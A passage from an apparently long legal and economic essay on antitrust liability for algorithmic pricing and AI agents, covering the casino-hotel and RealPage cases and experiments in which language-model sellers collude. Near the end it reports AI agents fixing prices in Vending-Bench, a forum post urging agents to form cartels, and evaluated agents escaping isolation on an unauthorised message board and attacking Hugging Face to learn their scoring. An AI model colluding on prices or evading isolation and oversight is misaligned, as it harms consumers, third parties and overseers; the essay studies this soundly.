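Competitors may also coordinate through a consultant or other contractor without all of them knowing it. In *VM Remonts* (2016), a Latvian company hired a contractor to help prepare a tender bid, unaware that the contractor was also preparing the bids of two competitors. According to the law firm Noerr, the contractor used the first company's draft price to set one competing bid 5% lower and the other 5% lower still. The Latvian authority fined the companies, but a regional court annulled the first company's fine because that company had not been involved in the coordination.

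A company answers for its employees, who act as part of it. The European Court of Justice held that an independent contractor is ordinarily a separate undertaking, so its client is not automatically liable for what it does. Global Compliance News (2016) lists three situations in which the client is liable:

- The contractor was in fact working under the client's direction or control.
- The client knew of the anticompetitive aims of its competitors and the contractor and intended to contribute to them.
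- The client could reasonably have foreseen the anticompetitive acts and was prepared to accept the risk.

Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar, finds the last condition the least satisfactory. It is also the least definite. Any company that hires a specialist in a small industry can foresee that the specialist may also work for its competitors, but it is unclear how much more the company must foresee before it becomes liable.

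In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the Commission compared a pricing algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under a company's direction or control, and concluded that the company is liable for the algorithm's effects. On that view, a deployer could not avoid liability because an AI model had chosen the price. But the comparison only helps to decide who is responsible for a concerted practice, and an authority would still have to prove that there was one.

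### Where EU law goes further, and where it stops

EU and US law differ most when competitors reveal their plans without promising anything. Suppose a seller tells a rival at a trade fair that it will raise its price by 10% in May. The rival says nothing and raises its own price by 10% in May. Under *Anic* and *T-Mobile*, the authority may presume that the rival used what it heard, and the rival would have to prove that it did not. In the United States, the conversation would be a plus factor, but a plaintiff would still have to prove an agreement. A jury might well infer one, as the jury did in *Foley*, a case against estate agents, so the difference is often in who bears the burden of proof.

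The EU test does not cover competitors that simply observe and anticipate one another. The two sellers in the earlier example could each charge the high price every month for fear of retaliation without infringing Article 101, as long as neither had contacted the other or signalled its intentions. Collective dominance under Article 102 might apply to them, but it is difficult to establish.

Pricing software and AI agents could make this gap more important. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces a prohibition modelled on Article 101, wrote in 2021 that it was "as yet unclear" whether authorities could object to autonomous tacit collusion without direct contact or a meeting of minds. In a briefing on AI agents, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) says existing law is probably insufficient if each company's agent independently learns to respond to the others, and suggests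 that new regulation may be needed.

Addleshaw Goddard is more confident about agents that communicate. Its example is Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, a post there urged other agents to form cartels. The firm thinks the people in charge of such agents might be liable if they had not set up safeguards. Such liability would be new, but it would fit the case law on exchanging sensitive information. Judging by *Eturas*, a court would have to decide whether a deployer knew of a message that only its agent had read, which could be difficult.

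By early 2026, the French competition authority had opened a public consultation on conversational agents, and a forum of UK regulators had asked for views on the regulatory challenges of agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). These requests for information did not settle how Article 101 or its UK counterpart applies to AI agents.

Addleshaw Goddard also raises the problem of information that every AI agent can find but people cannot. A company that publishes its prices normally has a good defence, because customers need to know them. That defence helped the pulp producers in *Wood Pulp II*, but it would be much weaker for a notice of future prices that only competitors' agents could read.

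## Court cases on competitors that share pricing software

The decided cases closest to rivals using copies of one AI model involve rivals that buy pricing software from the same company. Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued casino hotels over software from the same supplier. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, in August 2025, but the Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City case, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.*, in 2026. Both courts ruled only on whether the guests' allegations, if true, would justify a lawsuit, not on whether any hotel had fixed prices.

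### Hubs, spokes and rims

Competitors that use the same pricing software may never have dealt with one another. Each has a contract with the supplier, but courts usually judge vertical agreements, those between businesses at different levels of trade, under the rule of reason. Price fixing is illegal per se when the agreement is horizontal, or among competitors.

Lawyers compare a conspiracy formed through an intermediary to a wheel. The intermediary is the hub, its dealings with the individual competitors are the spokes, and the agreement among the competitors is the rim. The film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* formed a rim when they all complied with a demand that each knew the others had received. Without a rim, a plaintiff can challenge only the separate vertical agreements and must prove that they harmed competition.

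In a software case, the rim of the hub-and-spoke conspiracy would be an understanding among the users that they will all price as the software recommends. A plaintiff cannot prove this merely by showing that they all bought the software, since a hotel may want a good forecast of demand regardless of what its rivals do.

### Gibson v. Cendyn

Guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip alleged that the hotels had inflated their rates by using Rainmaker, a set of programs that Cendyn sells to hotels to forecast demand and recommend room prices. The software had an "autopilot" feature that could load the recommended prices directly into a hotel's own system. Hovenkamp, a law professor and co-author of a leading antitrust treatise, notes that the hotels did not have to follow the recommendations but usually did.

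A federal court in Nevada dismissed the case in May 2024. It held that the guests had not plausibly alleged that confidential information passed from one hotel to another through the algorithm, and that without this they had not adequately alleged an agreement among the hotels.

On appeal, the guests dropped the claim that the hotels had agreed with one another and argued instead that the hotels' contracts with Cendyn, taken together, had raised prices. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because the contracts left each hotel free to set its own prices and did not require it to share information with the others. In the court's view, the hotels did not restrain competition for guests by buying the same business tool.

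The Supreme Court declined to review *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* on 20 April 2026, according to Law360. The refusal left the lower court's decision in place without endorsing its reasoning.

### Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars

The Atlantic City guests sued Cendyn and casino hotels belonging to Caesars, MGM and Hard Rock. The trial court found their complaint much like the one in *Gibson* and dismissed it in September 2024. The Third Circuit reversed the dismissal on 29 July 2026.

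The guests alleged that the software connects to each hotel's internal systems and continuously receives the hotel's current prices and occupancy, which are not public. They said it analyses these figures along with the same data from competitors and produces new prices for each hotel several times a day. The trial court had faulted the guests for not alleging that the data was pooled, but the Third Circuit found several passages in the complaint that did. It refused to require a more detailed explanation of the algorithm, because outsiders could hardly explain how proprietary software works before the defendants had to disclose any evidence.

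The guests also alleged that each hotel knew the recommendations it received drew on its rivals' confidential data, and knew that its rivals knew this too. Cendyn had allegedly told the hotels that if they all adopted the software, each would get much higher prices than it could alone. One of its executives had publicly advised hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce. If all this is true, the hotels were in much the same position as the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit*.

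The hotels replied that they kept the final say over their prices. The Third Circuit said they could still have had an agreement, because conspirators fix prices when they agree on them, even if they don't always charge them. It accepted that the case might fail if the hotels had routinely departed from the recommendations. But they allegedly charged the recommended price 90% of the time, and Cendyn allegedly made departures difficult. Only certain employees could override a price, they were supposed to do so only in "extreme circumstances", and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often they did.

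The hotels adopted the software at various times between 2004 and 2018, and the trial court did not consider decisions spread over fourteen years to be parallel. The Third Circuit looked instead at the hotels' conduct from mid-2018, when all of them were using the software. It added that software that learns from data may become capable of coordinating prices only after more competitors have joined or the technology has improved, so the date a hotel signed up might be irrelevant.

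Prices and occupancy were further evidence of parallel conduct. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. Hard Rock was the one defendant that did not fit this pattern. It opened only in 2018, its prices showed no clear trend, and its occupancy mostly rose.

Parallel conduct was not enough, so the Third Circuit considered plus factors, giving particular weight to the economics of casinos. In 2017 gambling brought in about 72% of Atlantic City casinos' revenue and rooms only about 11%, so a hotel that leaves a room empty also loses what the guest might have spent in the casino. A hotel with falling occupancy should therefore have wanted to cut its prices. The court reasoned that the hotels could afford to keep prices high only if each knew that the others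 would not undercut it. It wrote that it could "think of no other explanation" and that this supported an inference of collusion.

Tacit collusion, which the court itself had discussed shortly before, could also explain the high room prices. High prices cost a casino hotel more than an ordinary one because it also loses gambling revenue, so they are stronger evidence of an agreement here than in most markets with few sellers. But they don't rule out tacit collusion, and the allegations about pooled data and Cendyn's promises suggest an agreement more strongly than the prices do.

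It is also unclear how much the software would help hotels collude. The Third Circuit wrote that AI can overcome the imperfect communication and costly monitoring that used to hinder cartels. In a footnote, it cited a 2019 study in which the economists Miklós-Thal and Tucker found that better forecasts can also hinder collusion, because they show each seller when customers will pay high prices and therefore when it has most to gain by undercutting its rivals.

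The guests do not have to resolve these doubts yet. At this stage, a court accepts their factual allegations as true and asks whether gathering evidence can reasonably be expected to reveal an agreement. The Third Circuit expressly made no finding about how Rainmaker works and noted that the guests would face a higher burden later. The phone carriers in *Text Messaging* won at that later stage, after both sides had gathered evidence.

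### Whether the two appeals courts disagree

Law firms describe the relation between the decisions differently. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) presents the Atlantic City ruling as a break from the Ninth Circuit and as the first by a federal appeals court to let a claim of algorithmic price fixing survive a motion to dismiss. *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, by Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), refers more cautiously to a potential conflict. Paul Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* describes the ruling as the first appellate decision to directly address what a plaintiff must plead to allege a hub-and-spoke conspiracy through an algorithm.

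The Ninth Circuit considered contracts between hotels and their supplier, while the Third Circuit considered an alleged agreement among the hotels. A court could therefore follow both decisions, holding that the contracts are harmless in themselves but that hotels may not use them to carry out a conspiracy. The Third Circuit does disagree with the two trial courts, which had refused to infer an agreement among hotels from similar facts.

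*Casinos Lose Bid For 3rd Circ. Redo In Room-Pricing Suit* (Santoni, 2026) reported on 5 October that the Third Circuit had refused the casinos' request to reconsider. A losing party ordinarily has 90 days after such a refusal to ask the Supreme Court for review, so the casinos have until about the beginning of January 2027.

### RealPage and Willow Bridge

RealPage supplies rent-setting software to large landlords. Renters have sued it and its customers in many cases, which are now before one federal judge in Tennessee. In 2023 he let the main claims proceed under the rule of reason. In a passage Hovenkamp quotes, the judge described landlords who agree to set rents using a pool of their competitors' proprietary data and reasonably believe their competitors are doing the same. In December 2024, in a case against Yardi, another supplier to landlords, a Seattle court went further and held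 that similar allegations could support a per se claim.

By October 2026, the parties to the Tennessee litigation were discussing a settlement. According to Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks*, the judge would not let state attorneys general join the negotiations but said he would consider their objections to the terms.

The Justice Department brought its own civil case and settled with RealPage in November 2025. Glad's *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech given on 14 May 2026 by the official who heads the department's criminal antitrust cases, summarises the terms. RealPage may use only rental data at least twelve months old and may not report rents for any area smaller than a state. It must also accept a court-appointed monitor and help the department in its continuing case against landlords. The settlement does not prohibit the software or algorithmic pricing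 in general.

*The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing*, PYMNTS's summary of an article by lawyers at Paul Weiss, notes that the RealPage settlements distinguish between using a competitor's data to train a pricing model and using it when the model recommends a price. A model trained on old data can learn how rents usually respond to vacancies, but a landlord whose price recommendations use a rival's current data may, in effect, learn what that rival is charging today.

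In July 2026 the department also settled with Willow Bridge, a property manager that used RealPage's software. The department alleged that landlords had pooled sensitive data and that the software contained rules that aligned their prices. It also alleged that Willow Bridge and other landlords had discussed rents, pricing strategies and the software's settings. Hovenkamp writes that the settlement goes beyond price fixing and prohibits exchanges of relevant pricing information when landlords are in a position to discuss prices.

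Conversations of that kind would support a conspiracy charge even if nobody had used an algorithm. The case therefore does little to show whether shared software could support a charge without such conversations. Neither settlement establishes what the law requires, because the companies accepted the terms without a trial.

### The Justice Department on large language models

In his speech, Glad also considered what would happen if the hub were a large language model, though he stressed that he was not announcing a theory the department would use to bring charges. In his example, two competitors adopt the same model, give it confidential data about prices or capacity, and follow its recommendations. He said the antitrust analysis begins if each understood that its data would influence the recommendations the other received and, with the right evidence, would need to go no further.

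Glad argued that an ordinary chatbot could become such a hub, because most AI providers train their models on what users type unless the users opt out. This seems less likely than he suggests. Contracts for business customers commonly exclude such training, and a competitor's prices would affect the model's weights only after the developer trained a new version, whereas Rainmaker allegedly used the data several times a day. A more plausible danger is a company that builds a pricing service around a language model and passes live data from one customer to the next, which Glad also mentioned. His example does not cover competitors whose copies have the same weights but receive no data from one another.

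Glad said that intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system." Under this view, executives who use a model to do what they could not lawfully do themselves are responsible, even if the model designed the pricing rule. He took the same view of executives who send an autonomous agent to coordinate with their co-conspirators' agents. But in each of his examples, a person has knowingly joined a scheme. He did not say who would be responsible if the agents began to coordinate without anyone intending it.

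He was optimistic about finding evidence. Each query to a language model leaves a log, and the engineers and data scientists who build a pricing tool may know enough to report collusion. The department now pays whistleblowers, and in January 2026 it announced its first reward, $1 million for information about bid rigging in online car auctions. The logs might ease the problem Kaplow described, that firms leave little evidence of agreement when they can coordinate easily. They would help less if they showed only that each company's agent was responding to public prices.

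When Glad spoke, trial courts had dismissed both hotel cases, and he contrasted them with the case against Yardi. He thought the outcome of all three depended on the rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors themselves. The Third Circuit later accepted that a plaintiff must allege a rim but made it easier to do so.

### State laws on pricing algorithms

An amendment to California's antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers common pricing algorithms, defined as methods used by two or more businesses that rely on competitors' data to recommend or influence prices. The amendment prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, which still requires an agreement. A separate provision applies even without an agreement among the competitors. It covers anyone who uses or distributes such an algorithm and "coerces another person to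 set or adopt a recommended price" (quoted in Hovenkamp).

The amendment also makes it easier to begin a lawsuit, because a complaint under the Cartwright Act need not include facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently.

Hovenkamp believes the California statute would have changed the result in *Gibson* if it had applied. This is doubtful under the coercion provision, because the Las Vegas hotels were free to reject the recommendations. The Atlantic City guests, who alleged restricted overrides and a compliance score, would have a better argument, but a court would still have to decide whether such pressure amounts to coercion. Hovenkamp also reports that the new law has been used against a program that recommends fuel prices based on competing gas stations' data and can change pump prices automatically.

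New York passed a narrower but stricter law in October 2025. It covers residential rents and applies to software that collects and analyses several landlords' data to recommend terms to them. The law treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on such recommendations as colluding, without proof of a separate agreement or coercion. Connecticut has also restricted rent-setting software that uses competitors' non-public data, without requiring an agreement.

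### Whether humans have to agree

Hovenkamp writes that under federal law, algorithmic collusion requires human participation, and liability depends on what the humans agreed to do. In his example, sellers report their costs, prices and sales to a software company and receive combined figures in return. They have agreed to exchange information, which is often lawful. If the company also gets each seller to commit to charging a recommended price, it has organised a price-fixing conspiracy, even though the sellers have not agreed on a price with one another. An AI program would manage such a cartel well because it can easily calculate the most profitable joint price from the sellers' costs and how much sales fall as prices rise.

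This account seems to require less than the rim that Glad and the Third Circuit insist on. A seller could promise to follow the software's recommendations without knowing whether any rival had done so, and it is hard to see what that seller would have agreed with its rivals. This difficulty does not arise in *RealPage*, where the landlords allegedly believed that their competitors used the same data and methods. But Hovenkamp also thinks the Ninth Circuit's approach in *Gibson* was wrong. The hotels' high rate of compliance is weak support for this criticism, since a hotel can follow good advice most of the time without having promised to.

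A commenter on the essay asked whether the law could reach a harder case, in which companies would tell their AI agents only to maximise profit, and the agents would communicate, learn that price competition is unprofitable, and keep prices high. If liability depends on what the humans agreed to, the law apparently could not reach this conduct, because each company gave a lawful instruction and none agreed to anything with its rivals.

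Hovenkamp quotes the economist Tibor Scitovsky, who wrote in 1941 that firms that learn from experience will eventually act as though they had combined. AI agents that learn this way just by observing one another's prices would be engaging in tacit collusion, which US law tolerates when people do it.

AI agents that exchange messages are a harder case. A company can be liable for a price-fixing agreement that its sales manager made without the directors' knowledge, and a court might reason similarly about an AI agent that the company put in charge of its prices. Hovenkamp observes that the Sherman Act does not specify who must agree, although he is explaining why a software supplier can be part of a conspiracy. To extend the point to AI agents, a court would have to accept that software can make a commitment, or that the company made one by deploying it. The courts in the hotel and rental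 cases did not have to decide this, because the plaintiffs alleged that human managers had understood and accepted the arrangement.

### Shared software and separate businesses

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the Atlantic City casino hotels, asked whether gas stations break the law by using Excel spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas. The Third Circuit took the concern seriously but answered that the guests suing the hotels had alleged much more than the use of identical tools. The hotels allegedly contributed confidential data, received prices calculated from everyone's data, and were each confident that the others would not undercut them. Under the reasoning of both the Third and Ninth Circuits, competitors may use the same software as long as they use it independently.

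The court borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who suggested replacing the algorithm with "a guy named Bob". If Bob may not collect confidential pricing plans from every seller in a market and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either. Bob is a third party in this comparison, and the sellers who listen to him remain separate businesses.

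The Third Circuit wrote that Rainmaker allegedly operated as "a single decision-maker or hub" for most of the market. The court used this phrase, which resembles the language of *Copperweld*, to explain how separate hotels could have conspired. If relying on one program had made the hotels a single enterprise, they could not have conspired under Section 1, and the guests would have lost. The court instead said the purpose of antitrust law is to preserve independent centres of decision-making. The Supreme Court refused to treat the football teams in *American Needle* as one entity because of the same concern.

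Caesars Entertainment owns Caesars, Harrah's and Tropicana in Atlantic City, and wholly owned sister companies cannot conspire with one another, whatever software they use. An unlawful agreement would have to include at least two separate owners, such as Caesars and MGM. Those owners bought the same software and, the guests allege, followed its recommendations nine times out of ten, but each kept its own profits and could have gone back to setting its own prices.

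## How copies of one model coordinate: experiments and incidents

The guests in the hotel cases based their claims on what the software supplier allegedly passed from one hotel to another. Copies of an AI model might coordinate even if nothing passes between them, because the same training may lead them to make similar choices in similar situations. They might also keep prices high through the threat of retaliation, as in tacit collusion in a repeated game, or agree on a plan by messaging each other.

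Sellers can coordinate through retaliation or messages whatever software they use. Only coordination through similar training depends on what the sellers have in common, and identical weights are the extreme case. But shared weights could also make retaliation and messaging easier, for instance if a copy can guess how another would respond to a price cut.

The forty copies in the example exchanged no messages, and a single purchase leaves no time for retaliation, so similar training is the most likely of these explanations.

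### Predicting another copy's choice

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, two copies with the same instructions and memory should give almost identical answers. A copy could then predict another's choice by working out its own, if it knew that the other was a copy and roughly what the other had been told.

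Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, later retitled *Collusive Pricing Under LLM*, analyse this correlation mathematically. In their model, two sellers ask the same language model whether to charge a high or a low price. The language model has a hidden preference for one of the two, which is the same for both sellers at any moment. Each seller's recommendation matches that preference with probability ρ, and random sampling makes ρ smaller. If the language model is equally likely to prefer either price, both sellers receive the same recommendation with probability

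ρ² + (1 − ρ)².

This is 82% when ρ is 0.9 but only 52% when ρ is 0.6. At 0.6, a seller can infer almost nothing about the other's recommendation from its own.

Suppose that each seller earns 3.2 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low price. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns 3.6 and the other 1.6. The low price earns more whatever the other seller does. Yet when ρ is 0.9, sellers that follow a high recommendation earn more on average, because the other seller has usually received one too:

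- after a high recommendation, 0.82 × 3.2 + 0.18 × 1.6 = 2.91
- after a low recommendation, 0.82 × 2 + 0.18 × 3.6 = 2.29

Cao and Hu assume that the provider periodically retrains the language model on the sellers' results. Since high recommendations appear to pay better, retraining makes them more common. Whether this can last depends on a threshold. Writing the profit when both sellers charge the high price as 2r, which makes r equal to 1.6 in this example, the threshold is

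ρ = ½ × (1 + √((2 − r)/r)) = 0.75.

Below the threshold, the sellers' recommendations differ so often that retraining always leads to low prices. Above it, the outcome depends on the language model's initial preference. When ρ is 0.9, a model that initially prefers the high price more than about 5% of the time ends up preferring it about 95% of the time. Businesses often set the temperature near zero to get consistent answers, which may push ρ above the threshold.

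This theoretical result depends on two strong assumptions. First, sellers must usually follow the recommendations, since overriding them has the same effect as lowering ρ. Second, the provider must learn from the sellers' profits, which contracts with business customers often prevent. The correlation itself, however, exists between two copies from the start, without retraining.

A copy that sets its own price could reason from the same figures. It will prefer the high price, with an expected profit of 2.91 instead of 2.29, if it treats its choice as evidence of what the other copy will choose, but the low price if it treats the other's price as fixed. Decision theorists disagree about which reasoning is correct, so a copy will not necessarily cooperate even if it can predict the other accurately.

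Differences in instructions also make the prediction less reliable. Cao and Hu cite experiments by Robinson and Burden (2025) in which language models cooperated 98% of the time when the task was described as a real business situation and 37% when it was described abstractly. A copy given one description would often be wrong about what a copy given the other would do. Differences in memory have a similar effect, because each seller soon builds up its own record of sales and plans.

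Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, measured how predictable copies are in practice by having inexpensive models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek set prices in a simulated market with four sellers. In the first round, when no seller had any history, copies of Google's Gemini charged $3.00 all 220 times and copies of Anthropic's Claude charged $2.50 all 220 times, even though the temperature was 1, which allows random variation. A copy of either model could therefore have predicted another copy's first price exactly. Copies of OpenAI's GPT varied too widely for that, with an average first price of $1.87, and DeepSeek's also varied widely, with an average of $2.74.

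Making the same choice did not always benefit the sellers. A cartel of all four would have charged $2.05. In four of the twenty markets with only Gemini copies, all four copies kept their price at $3.00 and described this as a stable cooperative outcome. They lost so many customers that each earned less than half the competitive profit.

### Shared mistakes

Sellers may also benefit from making the same mistakes. In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025) study two firms that use algorithms to predict which customers would pay full price and offer a discount to the rest. They prove that customers are worse off the more the algorithms' errors coincide, as long as each firm finds it profitable to follow its algorithm.

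Suppose two firms each use an algorithm that is right 90% of the time. A customer who would pay full price has a 19% chance of getting at least one discount by mistake if the algorithms' errors are independent, but a 10% chance if the errors are identical. A customer who can afford only the discounted price is wrongly refused a discount by both firms 1% of the time with independent errors and 10% of the time with identical ones.

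Firms prefer correlated errors when customers are quick to switch to a cheaper rival. For example, full price might be twice as profitable as the discounted price, and three quarters of customers might be willing to pay full price. By the paper's formula, the firms would then gain from correlation if fewer than a third of those customers would still pay full price while the other firm offers a discount. A firm may even give up some accuracy to use an algorithm that makes the same errors as its rival's.

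This effect can occur without firms exchanging messages, retaliating, or trying to keep prices high. But firms that train different models on similar data may also get correlated errors, so using the same weights is only one possible cause.

### Experiments with copies that differ only in their instructions or data

Economists began studying collusion among pricing algorithms before language models were in wide use. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that two copies of a simple trial-and-error program (a Q-learning agent) could learn to charge high prices and to punish each other for undercutting. The learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds or more, partly because the programs had no built-in information about business.

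Language models learn about business during training and need far less practice. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language-model agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions substantially affected prices. Concern about price wars was one cause of the high prices.

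Keystone, a consultancy, found the opposite in a market with the same demand. In eight simulations with pairs of GPT-4o agents and eight with pairs of o3-mini agents (both OpenAI models), prices fell to the competitive level. Sixteen runs are too few to be conclusive, but they show that copies of a language model do not always collude.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested which differences between sellers disrupt collusion. Most of their experiments used a DeepSeek model with 32 billion weights. Each seller saw its own prices, sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, and usually its rival's past prices, but never the demand formula. The researchers ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds each time. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92.

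| The two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies told to value future profit | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two copies told to consider only immediate profit | $1.47 | about 0% |
| One copy with each of these instructions | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient copies, only one of which saw its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| A patient copy and a patient 14-billion-weight model | $1.78 | 21% |
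| A patient copy and a Q-learning agent that kept learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| A patient copy and a Q-learning agent that had stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |

The first four pairings all used the same weights. Changing one copy's instructions cut the price increase by more than half, and hiding the rival's prices from one copy cut it by about two thirds. Shared weights were therefore not enough to produce the highest prices, and an investigator would need to know each copy's instructions and data as well as its model.

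Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion breaks down as the number of copies grows. Average prices were $2.00 with three sellers, $1.63 with four and $1.51 with five, and the five-seller markets never settled. But they compare all these prices with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Lee, who used the same demand and costs, calculated a competitive price of $1.33 for four sellers. The four copies therefore charged about 23% more than the competitive price, not the reported 11%. Adding sellers did weaken collusion, but the published percentages overstate how much.

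Telling copies to avoid collusion may or may not lower their prices. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5-mini, two patient copies charged $2.31 without that instruction and $1.04 with it, barely above their cost of $1.00. The DeepSeek copies in the position paper on certification charged more when given a similar instruction.

High prices alone do not show whether sellers fear retaliation. The patient copies often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war, but a model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Lee looked at how often sellers cut their own prices in the round after a rival undercut them. In the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude copies did so about half the time. Later the rate fell to 22% for Gemini and 18% for Claude, although prices often remained high.

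If copies rarely cut their prices in response to undercutting, fear of retaliation is a weak explanation for the high prices. The copies may have stopped experimenting once they found a price that seemed satisfactory. Some economists similarly attribute the results of the older Q-learning experiments to algorithms trying too few alternatives, though this is disputed.

### Markets with the same model and with different models

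An experiment that uses only copies of one model can't show whether their shared weights matter, because different models might have charged the same prices. Keppo and colleagues made a limited comparison by pairing the 32-billion-weight model with the 14-billion-weight one. The price was almost the same as with two identical copies, but it took an average of 458 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for the identical copies. Both models learned from the same larger DeepSeek model, so the result is weak evidence about models from competing developers. The Q-learning agents did disrupt collusion, but they are not language models.

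Lee's experiment is a better test. He compared markets where all four sellers used the same model, markets with two copies each of two models, and a market with one copy of each of four models. He ran each of the eleven combinations 20 times, for 200 rounds per run. The sellers could not communicate, and he instructed them only to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning competitors' strategies.

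When all four sellers used the same model, Claude copies earned 79% of the extra profit available to a perfect cartel, Gemini copies 72% and DeepSeek copies 24%. GPT copies earned less than the competitive profit, and their prices averaged $2.62 and never settled. The results for mixed markets follow. A negative figure means the sellers earned less than the competitive profit.

| Models in the market | Share of the cartel's extra profit | Average when each model had a market to itself |
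|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 76% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 29% |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 52% |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 32% |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 4% |
| All four | 2% | 40% |

The average across all the mixed markets was 31%, compared with 40% when the sellers used the same model. A difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Which models the sellers used mattered more than whether they all used the same one. Lee attributes the high prices in markets with Gemini to Gemini's high first price and its tendency to stop cutting before the price had fallen far.

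The market with all four models is the best evidence that variety reduces collusion. Its sellers earned much less of the extra profit than the same-model average, and the difference remained statistically significant on one of Lee's two main tests after he corrected for comparing seven mixtures. None of the other six mixtures differed significantly from its same-model average after this correction. But every mixture with GPT was unstable, so the GPT copy may have disrupted the four-model market more than variety did.

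Lee used the cheapest model from each developer and kept reasoning, the text a model writes to itself before answering, to a minimum, so stronger models may behave differently. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), language models chose a complete pricing rule before each of five repeated games. GLM-5 produced the highest prices when its reasoning was switched on, higher than those of any group of human participants. This suggests that more capable models may be better at colluding, but it does not show that they need a copy of themselves as a partner.

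### Dividing a market

Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing a market between them. According to Lee's summary, Lin and colleagues (2024) had two OpenAI agents choose how much of each of two products to make. Each agent could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. Without exchanging messages, each tended to withdraw from the product its rival made more cheaply.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) used a similar market to compare same-model pairs with mixed pairs of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. As Lee reports, the two kinds of pair colluded to a similar extent. This finding and Lee's results are evidence that copies do not collude much more readily with each other than with different models. Outside enforcement reduced collusion, but an instruction forbidding it did not.

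When sellers need to do different things, being identical may even be a disadvantage. If two copies in identical situations are choosing between two customers, and each wants the one the other doesn't choose, the same reasoning may lead both to the same customer. *The Symmetry Trap*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, proves a version of this for agents that start out identical and learn by gradual adjustment. These agents end up choosing at random with the same probabilities, although they would do better by taking different roles. The paper also reports supporting experiments with language models.

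The agents in Lin and colleagues' market avoided this difficulty because their costs differed, which gave each an obvious product to concentrate on. Copies with the same costs could use random sampling, different memories or an assigned number to decide which of them does what. Random sampling might therefore help copies divide a market, even though it makes it harder for them to choose the same price.

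### Agents that exchange messages

Language models coordinate faster when they can exchange messages. Cao and Hu report that in simulations by Wu and colleagues (2024), language models began to collude within 400 rounds without communicating, but reached price agreements within 30 rounds when they could communicate. An article in Stanford Computational Antitrust found that communication strengthened the tendency of two language-model agents to keep prices high and made them imitate human concerns about collusion.

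In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, coordinated prices with its competitors in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which AI models run vending machine businesses. The case shows that a model told to run a business may try to fix prices. It is not evidence that shared weights matter, since any competitor that can read a proposal can accept it.

A larger incident took place outside a simulated market, during a cybersecurity evaluation of OpenAI agents in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR thought their main aim was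 to find out how the evaluation scored them.

These agents coordinated on a far larger scale than in any pricing experiment, yet about 500 did not join the attack. Some may have declined, some may have been busy with other tasks, and others may never have seen the plan. Even copies with identical weights could have divided this way, because their memories differed by then. An investigator would have to examine each agent's own record, including which messages it had read, to establish what that agent had done.

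## Applying the single-entity and agreement tests to AI copies

No court has ruled on whether copies of an AI model are one actor or several. Goodwin's *Antitrust Authorities Rethink Coordination For The Digital Age* (2025), a law firm's overview, reported that no case had yet tested business practices in which AI agents make the decisions. The hotel and rental cases don't test this either, because the plaintiffs accuse human managers. Existing case law still gives a clear answer when one company runs all the copies, and a partial one when rival companies each run their own. If copies owned property in their own names, a court could reason only by analogy.

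### Copies run by one company

Suppose a retailer runs forty copies, each setting the prices in one of its shops. The copies have no legal personality, so the retailer is the only actor in law, and it cannot conspire with itself. The result would be the same if the copies were compared to staff, because under *Copperweld* a company's officers and divisions are parts of one actor. The U.S. Supreme Court feared that punishing coordination among autonomous units would discourage companies from delegating. The retailer could therefore give each copy its own budget, or put each shop into a wholly owned subsidiary, and remain one enterprise. *Viho* leads to the same result in the EU.

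Many US courts make an exception for employees who act for their own benefit. A copy that owns nothing does not seem to fit this exception, even if its instructions are to maximise sales in its own shop at the expense of the retailer's other shops. It has no separate economic interest, since everything it gains goes to the retailer.

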